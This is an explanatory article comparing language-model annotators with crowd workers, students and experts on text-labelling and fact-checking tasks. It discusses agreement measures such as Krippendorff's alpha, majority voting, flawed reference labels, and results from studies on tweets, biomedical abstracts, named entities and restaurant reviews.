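# Language-model annotators compared with crowd workers on labelling and fact-checking accuracy

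## What do annotators do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Annotators read texts and label each one according to written rules. Researchers in machine learning and the social sciences depend on this work, and for most of the past two decades they paid crowd workers, people who take small jobs through online platforms, to do much of it. Language models can now do the same work when given the rules and the text and asked for a label. In 2023, a team at the University of Zurich reported that ChatGPT labelled tweets more accurately than crowd workers. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for SAFE, a language model that checks facts with a search engine.

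Readers of the many comparisons that followed can easily confuse three claims: that a model gives the same labels as people, that it is right more often than they are, and that it can replace them with no loss to the researcher. None of these claims guarantees the others. For example, a model that is right more often than people will sometimes disagree with them.

### Two labelling tasks

Suppose a political scientist wants to know how many tweets concern content moderation, meaning social networks' removal of posts and suspension of users. She writes a codebook, a set of rules for labelling each text, which tells annotators to label tweets on this topic "relevant" and all others "irrelevant". An annotator reads "Facebook took down my cousin's bakery page and nobody there will tell us why" and labels it "relevant". "My feed has been very quiet this week" is harder to label. The writer may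 suspect the platform of hiding posts, or may only mean that friends are posting less. Unless the codebook has a rule for hints, two careful annotators can label this tweet differently.

The other task is to decide whether evidence supports a statement. A chatbot's answer to a question about Marie Curie may contain dozens of claims. Checkers usually break such an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, such as "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903". They then check whether a given source, such as an encyclopedia article, supports each one. Even a true statement counts as unsupported if the article contains nothing about it. This kind of judgement is older than chatbots. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave people pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. For example, "Oil prices drop"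 follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a report that a government plans to raise oil prices.

Crowd workers find annotation tasks on platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and they usually have no training beyond the instructions on the screen. Trained annotators, often research assistants, have learned one codebook and practised applying it. Experts know the subject itself, as a physician does when checking medical claims. A model annotator is a language model that receives the codebook and returns a label.

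Machine learning needs this labour because many models learn from labelled examples, and because developers test a model by comparing its output with trusted labels. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowds. Of those 100, 58% had done so to evaluate model output, 45% to code texts for qualitative analysis and 38% to train models. Social scientists use labels as measurements, so wrong labels can lead to wrong findings.

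### Accuracy, agreement and chance

Accuracy is the share of items on which an annotator's label matches the reference label, which researchers treat as correct (the older name is "gold standard"). Reference labels usually come from other annotators, such as a majority vote among crowd workers or two research assistants who have discussed their disagreements. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) ran 48 models on tasks from Old English grammar to film reviews. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, they remark that "accuracy" against the labels of fallible people is perhaps better read as agreement between annotators.

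Agreement is how often two annotators give the same label, whether or not the label is right, so two people who misread a codebook in the same way agree perfectly. Researchers still rely on agreement because they assume that data are reliable if the people who coded them demonstrably agree, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). Independent readers are unlikely to keep choosing the same labels unless something in the texts and the codebook leads them to.

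Annotators can also agree by chance, which can make a high agreement rate misleading. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) works through a case in which 95% of the items carry one of two labels. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

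Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. In the general form that Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives it,

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

where the chance figure comes from the overall mix of labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, guessing gives 0, and anything below 0 is worse than guessing. In the example just given, annotators disagree on 10% of items where chance predicts 9.5%, so alpha is about −0.05. Researchers commonly take 0.8 as the mark of good agreement. The measure also works with more than two annotators, with gaps in the data, and with scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is.

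Correcting for chance agreement can reverse the ranking of two labelling tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students in politics, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, working alone from written codebooks. On whether a text concerned commercial issues, the average pair agreed on 90% of the texts, but alpha was only 0.37, because few texts did and it was easy to agree on "no". On fiscal policy, the average pair agreed less often, on 88% of the texts, but alpha was higher, at 0.73. With only 100 texts and a rare label, a single changed answer can move alpha a good deal, so the exact values deserve some caution. A low alpha can also result from a vague codebook rather than careless annotators. After the three rewrote one such codebook and labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27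 to 0.64.

All of this assumes that annotators work independently. Running the same model twice over the same texts and computing alpha on the two sets of labels measures repeatability, the consistency of one annotator with itself. People vary in this way too, but *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that studies rarely report it. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each to judge whether a summary fits its article, and the alpha of each model with itself was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. A low alpha indicates errors, since a model that answers both yes and no to the same question must be wrong once, but a high alpha is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Tichý and colleagues found that Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite, with its randomness turned down, gave identical labels on every run but labelled less accurately than GLM-5.1, which changed some of its answers.

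### Majority voting

Single crowd workers make many mistakes, so researchers usually ask several and keep the label most of them chose. In a classic study, Snow and colleagues bought ten labels per item on five tasks, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82. On the task that used sentence pairs, the majority of ten workers matched the expert reference 89.7% of the time; experts had agreed with one another 91% to 96% of the time on various parts of the same data. For ratings of the emotion in headlines, the researchers averaged the workers' scores, and it took about four workers to equal one expert.

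If workers err independently and each is right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, the majority answer of three workers is right 78% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441). With five workers it is 84%, and it approaches 100% as more are added, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Majority voting improves accuracy only if each worker is right more than half the time. If three workers are each right 40% of the time, their majority answer is right only 35% of the time.

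Some real workers are careless, and a few workers often do most of the tasks. Snow and colleagues weighted each worker's votes by that worker's record on items with expert labels, which raised accuracy on the sentence pairs by a further four points on average.

The gain in that calculation comes mostly from the voters' independence, and repeated runs of one model are not independent. Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority of three runs of each model. The accuracy of their best model, Qwen 3, rose from 79.4% to 80.6%, whereas three independent voters who were each right 79.4% of the time would have reached 89%. Their weakest model rose from 59.1% to 61.4%. Rewording the question does not solve this problem. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that voting over as many as ten differently worded prompts with the same meaning made a model's labels far more stable, but that voting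 may only reinforce the wrong answer where the model has a systematic bias.

In two studies, combining votes from different models barely improved on the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on sentence pairs. Each pair had been labelled by 100 people, whose majority label served as the reference. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine voters with that correlation are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% predicted by a simulation with independent errors. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models, with the best jury of three beating the best single model by 0.06 points.

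People are not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Some of the models' shared "errors" may also reflect problems with the reference labels, since nine models that disagree with a narrow majority of people are not clearly wrong. But such problems are unlikely to explain all the shared errors, because the nine models were again worth about two independent votes on a separate set of preference questions with fixed answers.

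### When the reference labels are wrong

In one task, Snow and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 examples. The majority disagreed with the expert label only once, by nine votes to one, and the majority was right, because the expert label had classed the Egyptian president as the head of a company. One wrong label in 177 does no harm, but other datasets have much higher error rates.

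In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a group of models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets in which the reference label records whether a text is consistent with a source. Where the models and the reference differed, two of the researchers decided the correct label without seeing either one. In one typical case, the source named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, the text was "She is the nominee in 2016", and the reference label was "inconsistent". Between 6% and 21% of the reference labels were wrong, and models performed up to 15% better on the corrected labels. The method favours the models because the researchers reviewed only disagreements. Errors shared by the models and the reference stayed in place, and a correction could raise the models' score but never lower it.

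Errors on that scale in the reference labels can make a less accurate annotator score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose the reference labels are right on 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions. Model A is right on 950, and its errors are independent of the errors in the reference labels. Model B is right on only 900, but it repeats 50 of the 100 reference errors. Scored against the reference labels, Model A gets about 860 questions right and Model B gets 900.

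| Out of 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 950 | 900 |
| Model and reference both right | 855 | 850 |
| Model and reference both wrong | 5 | 50 |
| Measured accuracy | 86% | 90% |

On a yes/no question, a model and a reference that are both wrong give the same answer, so the last two counts are both scored as correct. Model A is five points more accurate than Model B but scores four points lower. A flawless model would score 90% here, the same as Model B, and a model could score higher only by repeating some of the references' mistakes.

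A model and the reference labels used to score it can share errors. A misleading phrase may lead to the same mistake in both, or the people who made the reference labels may have seen the model's suggestions first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines the second situation. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided (F1 rewards a model for finding the items that deserve a label and penalises false alarms). The reported performance was significantly higher against labels from people who had reviewed model suggestions.

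The distortion can also lower models' scores. If the reference labels come from people, a crowd worker may share the misreadings in them while a model does not, and the model is then marked wrong for a correct answer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, lists among its limitations that scoring against the majority human label puts any system that sets a different threshold for hate speech at a structural disadvantage. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, that the reference is wrong, or that the text allows both readings, and that the score is the same in each case.

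Later studies avoid the problem in four ways. Some take the correct labels from a source other than the annotators. Tichý and colleagues, for example, used film-review snippets labelled according to the whole review's verdict on Rotten Tomatoes, which is a rough guide because a positive review can contain a negative sentence. Others use adjudication, in which another reviewer decides who was right when two annotators disagree. A third method is to give every annotator the same hidden test items, whose answers the researchers already know. The last is to compare a model's agreement with people to the agreement among people themselves. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing one randomly chosen person with a model on each item and testing whether alpha falls by more than a small margin. Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of its 201 pairings of a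 model with a dataset passed.

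## Do language models label text more accurately than crowd workers?

In the first systematic comparison, in 2023, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling text. Researchers who later gave crowd workers better conditions found smaller leads, as small as two points in one study. The newest research also compares models with doctoral students, a higher standard than crowd workers. The better models agree with the students about as often as the students agree with one another.

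### The Zurich study

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, used 6,183 texts, mostly from their own research on content moderation. These included 2,382 tweets and 1,606 newspaper articles on the subject from 2020 and 2021, and 1,856 tweets by members of the US Congress. They added 339 English tweets from January 2023 because ChatGPT might have memorised older texts during training. Research assistants trained in the codebook supplied the reference labels.

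The simplest task was to decide whether a text was about content moderation or, for the Congress tweets, about politics. In other tasks, annotators sorted tweets into six topics or fourteen policy frames, such as "economy" and "morality". They also judged whether the writer saw content moderation as a problem or a solution, and what stance the writer took on Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

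The crowd workers and ChatGPT received identical instructions. The workers had Amazon's elite "Master" status on Mechanical Turk, were based in the United States, and had approval rates above 90% on earlier jobs. Two workers labelled each text. The ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo, received each text in a new chat session. It labelled each text four times, twice at the default randomness setting and twice at a lower one.

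The model was more accurate than the crowd on most tasks, and its average lead was about 25 percentage points. On the relevance task, its accuracy was 83% for the Congress tweets, 81% for the news articles, 70% for the content moderation tweets and 59% for the tweets from 2023. The last score is weak, since random guessing would score 50% on a yes/no question. The model often mislabelled tweets about the suspension of particular users. The researchers attribute this to the prompt, which contained no examples of such tweets. They doubt that memorisation explains the better scores on older texts, because the model was well ahead of the crowd on another task with the same 2023 tweets. Each label from the model cost less than a third of a cent, about one-thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

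Two crowd workers gave a text the same label 56% of the time, and two trained annotators did so 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a lower one. The paper presents this as higher agreement than people achieve, but the ChatGPT figures measure only how consistently one model repeats its own labels, while the human figures measure agreement between different people.

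Gilardi and colleagues scored accuracy only on texts that both trained annotators had labelled the same way. Those annotators agreed on 79% of texts on average, so the scores exclude roughly a fifth of the material, probably the hardest fifth. The model and the crowd were scored on the same texts, so the filter does not by itself explain the model's lead. However, the accuracies are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary sample, and the size of the lead on the excluded texts is unknown. It might have been larger, since the model's advantage tended to grow on tasks where the trained annotators agreed less (a correlation of −0.37), although this comes from a small set of tasks.

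The bigger problem is that the study compares ChatGPT with individual crowd workers, whereas researchers normally pool the workers' labels. Each text had two crowd labels, so there was no majority when they differed.

### A task with a known answer

In the Zurich study, the trained annotators' labels counted as the truth, so no model could have outscored them. Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, avoided this by choosing a question whose answer does not depend on any annotator. He took 500 tweets that US senators posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party, and asked GPT-4, crowd workers and political scientists to guess each author's party from the text alone. Some tweets attack the other party by name, but others give little away, such as a message mourning a friend, so nobody could be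 expected to get them all right.

He published the final results as *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2024), with three experts instead of the original two. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, the average expert 83.0% and the average crowd worker 80.4%. Ten workers labelled each tweet, and their most common answer was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the experts' majority vote. Pooling the workers' answers cut GPT-4's lead over them from 13 points to 8.

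Ten independent voters who were each right 80.4% of the time would have reached about 98%. The workers scored far lower, which suggests that many of them misjudged the same tweets. In one tweet, a senator supported Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Eight of the ten workers and two of the three experts guessed that the senator was a Democrat, presumably because they associate the party with minority rights. The senator was a Republican, and GPT-4 guessed correctly. When Törnberg asked the model for its reasons, it connected the message with opposition to abortion. He warns that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

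In Törnberg's first trial, which had no strict quality checks, the workers' accuracy was not significantly better than chance. He then admitted only Masters and included four easy control questions in every batch of fifty, such as a tweet whose author professes to be a Democrat. If a worker missed any of the four, he rejected the whole batch. He also rejected work whose accuracy was statistically no better than guessing. An ordinary project could not do this, because it would need to know the right answers beforehand. The crowd's scores are therefore better than a typical researcher would have got from the same workers.

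There are two reasons for caution about the model's score. First, the tweets were public before GPT-4's training ended, so the model may have seen some of them next to their authors' names. Törnberg also tested the model on randomly chosen users, whose party is not public knowledge, to check that it performed about as well on them. Second, a senator's party is a fact about the author, whereas most codebooks are used to label features of the text. A model that is good at guessing an author's party may not be as good at applying a researcher's definition of, say, a policy frame.

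Törnberg extended the test to 11 countries, and in all of them GPT-4 scored higher than two conventional classifiers he had trained on thousands of labelled tweets. Some of the differences were not significant, and the crowd workers and experts labelled only the American tweets. Some evidence also comes from Spanish, where Bermejo and colleagues gave four models and human coders 210 news articles about a government payment programme. The models came closer to the reference answers, according to Esade's summary, *LLMs outperforming humans in complex text analysis is good news for researchers*.

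### Pooled crowd labels

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a crowd managed as an experienced requester would manage it, with training, monitoring between batches and a statistical method for combining labels. Neither Gilardi and colleagues nor Törnberg ran their crowds this way. Annotators labelled 3,177 fragments from 200 biomedical abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The abstracts dated from 2022 or later, too recent to have been in GPT-4's training data. A physician who had helped write the codebook provided the reference labels.

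Workers first had to watch a tutorial and label a practice abstract. Those who passed worked in one of two groups, each with its own screen design. The more elaborate design included a time lock to discourage hasty answers. 415 workers took part, and each fragment received 20 labels from each group. The researchers released the abstracts in four batches. After every batch, a doctoral student in informatics compared the workers' labels with his own on ten abstracts, and the team barred workers who did badly.

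Even so, most individual workers were right on only 20% to 30% of the fragments, and taking a simple majority vote of the 20 labels did not fix this. More elaborate methods give better workers more weight. The most successful, one-coin Dawid-Skene, starts with a provisional label for each fragment and estimates how often each worker matches those labels. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to the workers who matched more often, and repeats the two steps until the labels stop changing.

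| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple majority of 20 workers | 44% to 48% |
| Best pooled crowd labels | 81.5% |
| GPT-4, majority of five runs | 83.6% |
| Doctoral student in informatics | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 and crowd labels together | 87.5% |

With good management and the right formula, the crowd came within about two points of GPT-4. But the researchers tried 48 combinations of eight formulas, three rules for discarding bad workers' labels and two screen designs, and only four scored above 70%. They could pick the best because they had the physician's labels for every fragment. A researcher without such labels would not have known which combination to choose, and a plain majority vote would have scored more than 35 points below GPT-4. The crowd also cost $4,508 and took weeks, while GPT-4 cost $122 and took two days.

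Pooling GPT-4's labels with the crowd's, as if GPT-4 were one more worker, produced the highest score. With labels from the more elaborate screen, two of the pooling formulas reached 87.5% and 87.0%, above both GPT-4 alone and the doctoral student. The gain came mainly from findings. GPT-4 recognised only 78% of the fragments that the physician had labelled as findings, while the best pooled crowd labels identified 85%. GPT-4 was better on every other category, so the formulas could draw on the crowd's labels for findings and GPT-4's for nearly everything else.

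Adding the crowd's labels to GPT-4's improved on GPT-4's accuracy in only two of 16 combinations of formula and screen design, and lowered it in the other 14. Accuracy also generally fell as more workers were added. GPT-4's labels may have helped the formulas identify reliable workers. On the elaborate screen, with no workers removed, the one-coin Dawid-Skene formula scored 51.7% on the crowd's labels alone and 87.3% with GPT-4's label added. A few crowd labels can improve on a good model's labels, but researchers need some expert labels to check whether they have.

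This study compared labels with those of a single physician, and not every mismatch is a clear error. For example, GPT-4 labelled a fragment about how a technique would help predict the course of a disease as "purpose", while the physician labelled it "method". A member of the team reviewed 200 mismatches between GPT-4 and the physician and attributed 41% to ambiguous text. Another 26.5% needed context from the rest of the abstract, twice the share among the crowd workers' mismatches.

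### Current models and careful readers

If many mismatches come from ambiguous texts, a score against one set of labels is a poor measure of an annotator's quality. Nakamura and colleagues therefore assumed no correct answer and asked whether a model's labels differ from a careful reader's any more than careful readers' labels differ from one another.

Their 14 studies were all in political science, 13 of them from the field's leading journals, and each supplied one yes/no task. One task was to find moral rhetoric in political texts, and another was to find criticism of Western dysfunction in news reports. They added the fourteenth as a hard case because its concept, the framing of climate change as a security threat, is rare and difficult even for scholars to define. For each task, 13 models labelled the same 100 texts as the students, using the same codebook. The models ranged from Mistral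 7B, a small model from May 2024, to GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

The researchers then split the studies into two groups of seven, according to whether the students' alpha was above or below 0.4.

| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and students (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Model matches the third student when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
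| Model matches the third student when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

In the first group, the best models agreed with the students slightly more than the students agreed with one another. The researchers describe the models as "comparable" to people, but that overstates the performance of the weakest, since 0.47 is well below 0.61. In the second group, every model but Mistral 7B did at least as well as the students, but the students' own agreement was low. On one task, finding emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, their alpha was −0.02, about the same as guessing. They could not tell from the codebook whether the customary thanks and praise of parliamentary debate should count.

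Recent medium-sized and large models performed similarly, and models that anyone can download did about as well as the best commercial ones.

For the last two rows of the table, the researchers set aside the labels of each of the three students in turn. They called a text clear if the other two students agreed on its label and ambiguous if they didn't, then checked how often each model matched the student set aside. In the first group of studies, the average match was 89% on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones.

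When three students disagree on a yes/no question, they split two to one, so the figure for ambiguous texts is the rate at which a model agreed with the majority. The models did so about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. Two models picked at random would also disagree with each other more often on these texts, giving different labels to about 25% of them, compared with roughly 8% of the texts on which all three students agreed.

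Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the texts or the rules, and that researchers should not assume the model is at fault. The pattern supports this conclusion, but readers can also disagree about a text because its one correct reading is easy to miss. In that case some of the annotators are wrong, and agreement figures cannot show whether the models are wrong more often than the people. The study therefore shows that good models behave like careful readers, but not which of the two is more accurate.

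### The effect of a clearer codebook

Rewriting the rules can help show whether disagreement comes from ambiguous rules or careless reading. The codebook whose revision raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 was for a study of the advice that US leaders receive in international crises. Annotators had to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had a sharper definition, rules on what to include and exclude, and instructions for mixed cases. With it, several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students.

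The students had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Practice cannot explain why the models improved, or why a new group of crowd workers disagreed less under the new codebook than another group had under the old one. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

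The rewriting increased agreement among annotators but did not necessarily make their labels more accurate. A rule to answer "no" when in doubt would also raise agreement, and the researchers warn that forcing unclear texts into a category this way can make the measurement less valid. For texts that stay ambiguous, they propose reporting a range of results instead of a single figure.

### Crowd workers against current models

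To compare language models with crowd workers, Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 Americans through an online platform in June 2026. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one task, and 10 to 13 workers did each task. The survey blocked copying and pasting and included several bot checks to keep workers from using a chatbot to label the texts.

The models' average alpha with the students was 0.329, compared with 0.199 for the crowd workers. The models were closer to the students on 11 of the 14 tasks. The crowd workers were well ahead on the task about Western dysfunction, at 0.432 to 0.215, and had a smaller lead on a task about finance. On the third exception, gun control, the two alphas were nearly equal and slightly below zero, so neither group matched the students better than chance. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered their prediction that the models would do better,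 which makes it less likely that they went looking for a favourable result.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret because of the way the researchers chose the texts. For each task, they took the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. On the first ten, almost every model gives the same label, so a single model has little chance to make a mistake of its own. On the other ten, the models are split, so many of them are bound to differ from any given student. Neither set resembles an ordinary sample, and the gap on ordinary texts could be larger or smaller. The alphas also compare individual workers with individual students. As in Zurich, nobody measured how close the pooled answer of ten workers would have come.

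A small check with subject experts gave mostly similar results. Two specialists labelled the 20 texts on climate security and three labelled the 20 on fiscal policy. Where the models agreed with one another, the experts agreed among themselves 93% of the time, and the models matched them 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the crowd. On the texts that split the models, the experts agreed among themselves only 60% of the time, and crowd workers matched them more often than the models did (66% against 56%). With ten such texts per task, this difference may well be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that models do best on the hardest cases.

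### How good were the human readers?

Whether models match human labellers depends on who the labellers are. In this study they were the paper's own authors, students who knew what they were testing and were not specialists in most of the 14 subjects. Three of the original studies had human labels for the same question, and the students disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with one another, so they were probably not unusually poor readers.

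Most of the original codebooks were not available, so the researchers rebuilt them from the published articles with the help of GPT-5.5, and a codebook that a model helped to write may suit models. To check this, they repeated the work on three other studies that had detailed codebooks written by the original researchers or later specialists. In one, annotators assigned reports of political violence in Pakistan to 12 categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three students averaged 0.46. In the other two studies, the best models agreed with the original annotators about as well as those annotators had agreed with one another.

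The students also worked without a training round, in which content analysts normally practise on sample texts, compare their answers and settle how to handle difficult cases. This was deliberate, because the models would not have benefited from those discussions. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more, and that their results do not show how models compare with such a team.

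Training does not guarantee agreement, though. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues taught 24 linguistics students for a semester to label evaluative language in TED talks (*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, 2026). The students had to say whether a sentence expressed a feeling, judged a person's conduct or assessed the quality of a thing. In many subject areas, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, both with one another and with a senior researcher whose labels served as the reference. For example, one student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of a thing, and another labelled it as a judgement of people.

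The models' labels matched the senior researcher's more closely than the students' labels did, and the best model, after further training on the task, reached an F1 score of 0.77. But all the students were working in a foreign language, and they never met in pairs to resolve their differences. The guidelines also didn't tell them whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. The reference labels were one person's reading, on a task the researchers call highly subjective, so the results show that the models can reproduce that reading, which another expert might not share.

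## On which labelling tasks do people still do better?

In recent tests, trained people and experts did better than models when annotators had to mark exact phrases or follow a project's own conventions. However, in a study of restaurant reviews that compared crowd workers, students, an expert and a model, the crowd workers' labels were the least useful overall and the expert's were the most useful. Most of the models that did worse than people were small or are now more than a year old, and current models follow unusual definitions much more closely. A low score can also come from the prompt, the codebook or the reference labels. Subjective labels such as "offensive" may have no single correct answer.

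### Names in 19 datasets

In named-entity labelling, an annotator decides which words in a text are names and labels each name as a person, an organisation or a location. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 19 datasets in a range of languages. The human annotators were volunteers from the language-technology research community, and the models received the same written guidelines. The researchers deliberately did not refine the prompts.

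Claude Sonnet 4 did best among the models, with an average F1 of 0.497 against the labels of the most active volunteer on each dataset. Volunteers matched one another with an average F1 of 0.741. Both figures measure agreement, so some mismatches may be the volunteer's mistakes. The human figure is also uncertain, because in four of the newest datasets only 5% to 12% of the documents had labels from two people.

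The number of names the models marked suggests that many of the mistakes were their own. In one set of English texts, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. The researchers suspect it often labelled generic references to organisations, which are not names. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did.

The models also often labelled countries and other political units as locations, but the guidelines class them as organisations, which most readers would not expect. Each such mistake counts as both a false location and a missed organisation, so a model that overlooks this rule can have a low F1 even if it finds every name. People find these two labels difficult as well. For example, "The White House" is an organisation when it announces a policy and a location when a meeting takes place there. In the Korean texts, the volunteers' agreement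 with one another, measured by F1, was 0.945 for names of people but only 0.443 for organisations.

The project also uses agreement scores to catch volunteers who have misunderstood the guidelines, whereas nobody corrected the models. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, tried to give a model equivalent training. GPT-4o marked disease names in medical abstracts and sorted them into four categories. It then labelled five sample abstracts, and a second copy of the model compared the results with the reference labels and rewrote the guidelines to prevent the same mistakes. In another version, a human expert rewrote the guidelines.

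| Instructions given to GPT-4o | F1 |
|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 |
| Full guidelines | 0.46 |
| Guidelines revised by the model | 0.50 |
| Guidelines revised by an expert | 0.58 |

The lowest agreement among the people who labelled this collection was about 0.8, so better instructions closed roughly half the gap. GPT-4o also recognised most of the diseases. Even with the short prompt, it scored 0.74 when the researchers ignored the categories and accepted partly overlapping phrases. Its main difficulty was choosing the exact words and the right category.

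Part of the remaining gap came from conventions in the reference labels. For example, the labels class "adenomatous polyposis coli" as a disease term even where it refers to a gene, and Kim and colleagues think that experts relabelling the texts today would probably mark it as a gene. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same problem in political science, where reference labels can reflect habits that nobody could infer from the codebook. People who have worked on the project may know those habits, but a model given only the codebook has no information about them.

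GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, and the other two models were the cheaper versions in their families. Trained volunteers beat these models when the prompt was plain, but the results don't show whether volunteers would beat the best models of late 2026.

### Restaurant reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of annotator on German restaurant reviews. Annotators recorded what a reviewer thought of each part of the visit. For example, "The pasta was superb but the waiter ignored us" is positive about the food and negative about the service. In a harder version of the task, they also marked the words that each opinion was about, which in this example are "pasta" and "waiter".

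Three crowd workers from Prolific and three students labelled each of 1,000 sentences, and the researchers took a majority vote within each group. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, labelled every sentence five times with 30 worked examples in its prompt. The expert was a doctoral student with experience of the task.

The researchers did not score these labels directly. Instead, they used each set of labels to train or prompt four systems, and tested the systems on 924 other sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. If a system learns more from one set of labels, those labels are presumably better. In the easier version of the task, the source of the labels made a difference of less than two points for every system. The differences were larger in the harder version:

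| System that learned from the labels | Crowd workers | Students | Gemma 3 27B | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| MvP | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, given examples | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given further training | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

The scores are F1 out of 100. Paraphrase and MvP are older methods built on a small language model. Gemma's labels were better than the crowd's for all four systems, and about as good as the students' on average. The expert's labels were best for three of the four systems. The fourth, Gemma, did best with Gemma's labels, probably because the same model had produced them.

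Crowd workers often marked overly long phrases, or split a phrase into single words and labelled each one separately. The expert had helped to curate an existing dataset and had the advantage of reviewing its labels, while the other annotators started from scratch. The expert kept 1,333 of the 1,435 labels unchanged, so the final labels came from two rounds of work.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Donhauser and colleagues pooled the four systems, only the difference between crowd workers and students was statistically significant. Google has since replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, so the expert's lead over the model may be out of date.

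### Codebooks that redefine ordinary words

Social scientists often give a familiar word a special meaning. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions of "protest" in four published codebooks. The codebooks are those of ACE, a programme for extracting information from text; ACLED and CAMEO, which cover political events around the world; and the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States.

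| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | One person | None |
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Included as a riot | Included |
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded | Included | Not recorded |

A report that angry young people smashed shop windows could count as a protest under one codebook and not under another. An annotator who relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" will get some of these cases wrong, even if they understand the report.

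An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024), tested whether small open models apply such definitions. It gave the models three real codebooks and compared their labels with those from the original projects. The best F1 scores were 0.65 for protests in the United States, 0.57 for political violence in Pakistan and 0.21 for party manifestos, which had 142 categories. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 0.51 on the protest reports. The models did badly, but the study doesn't show how much better another group of people would have done, because it used the original projects' labels as the reference and had no separate human score.

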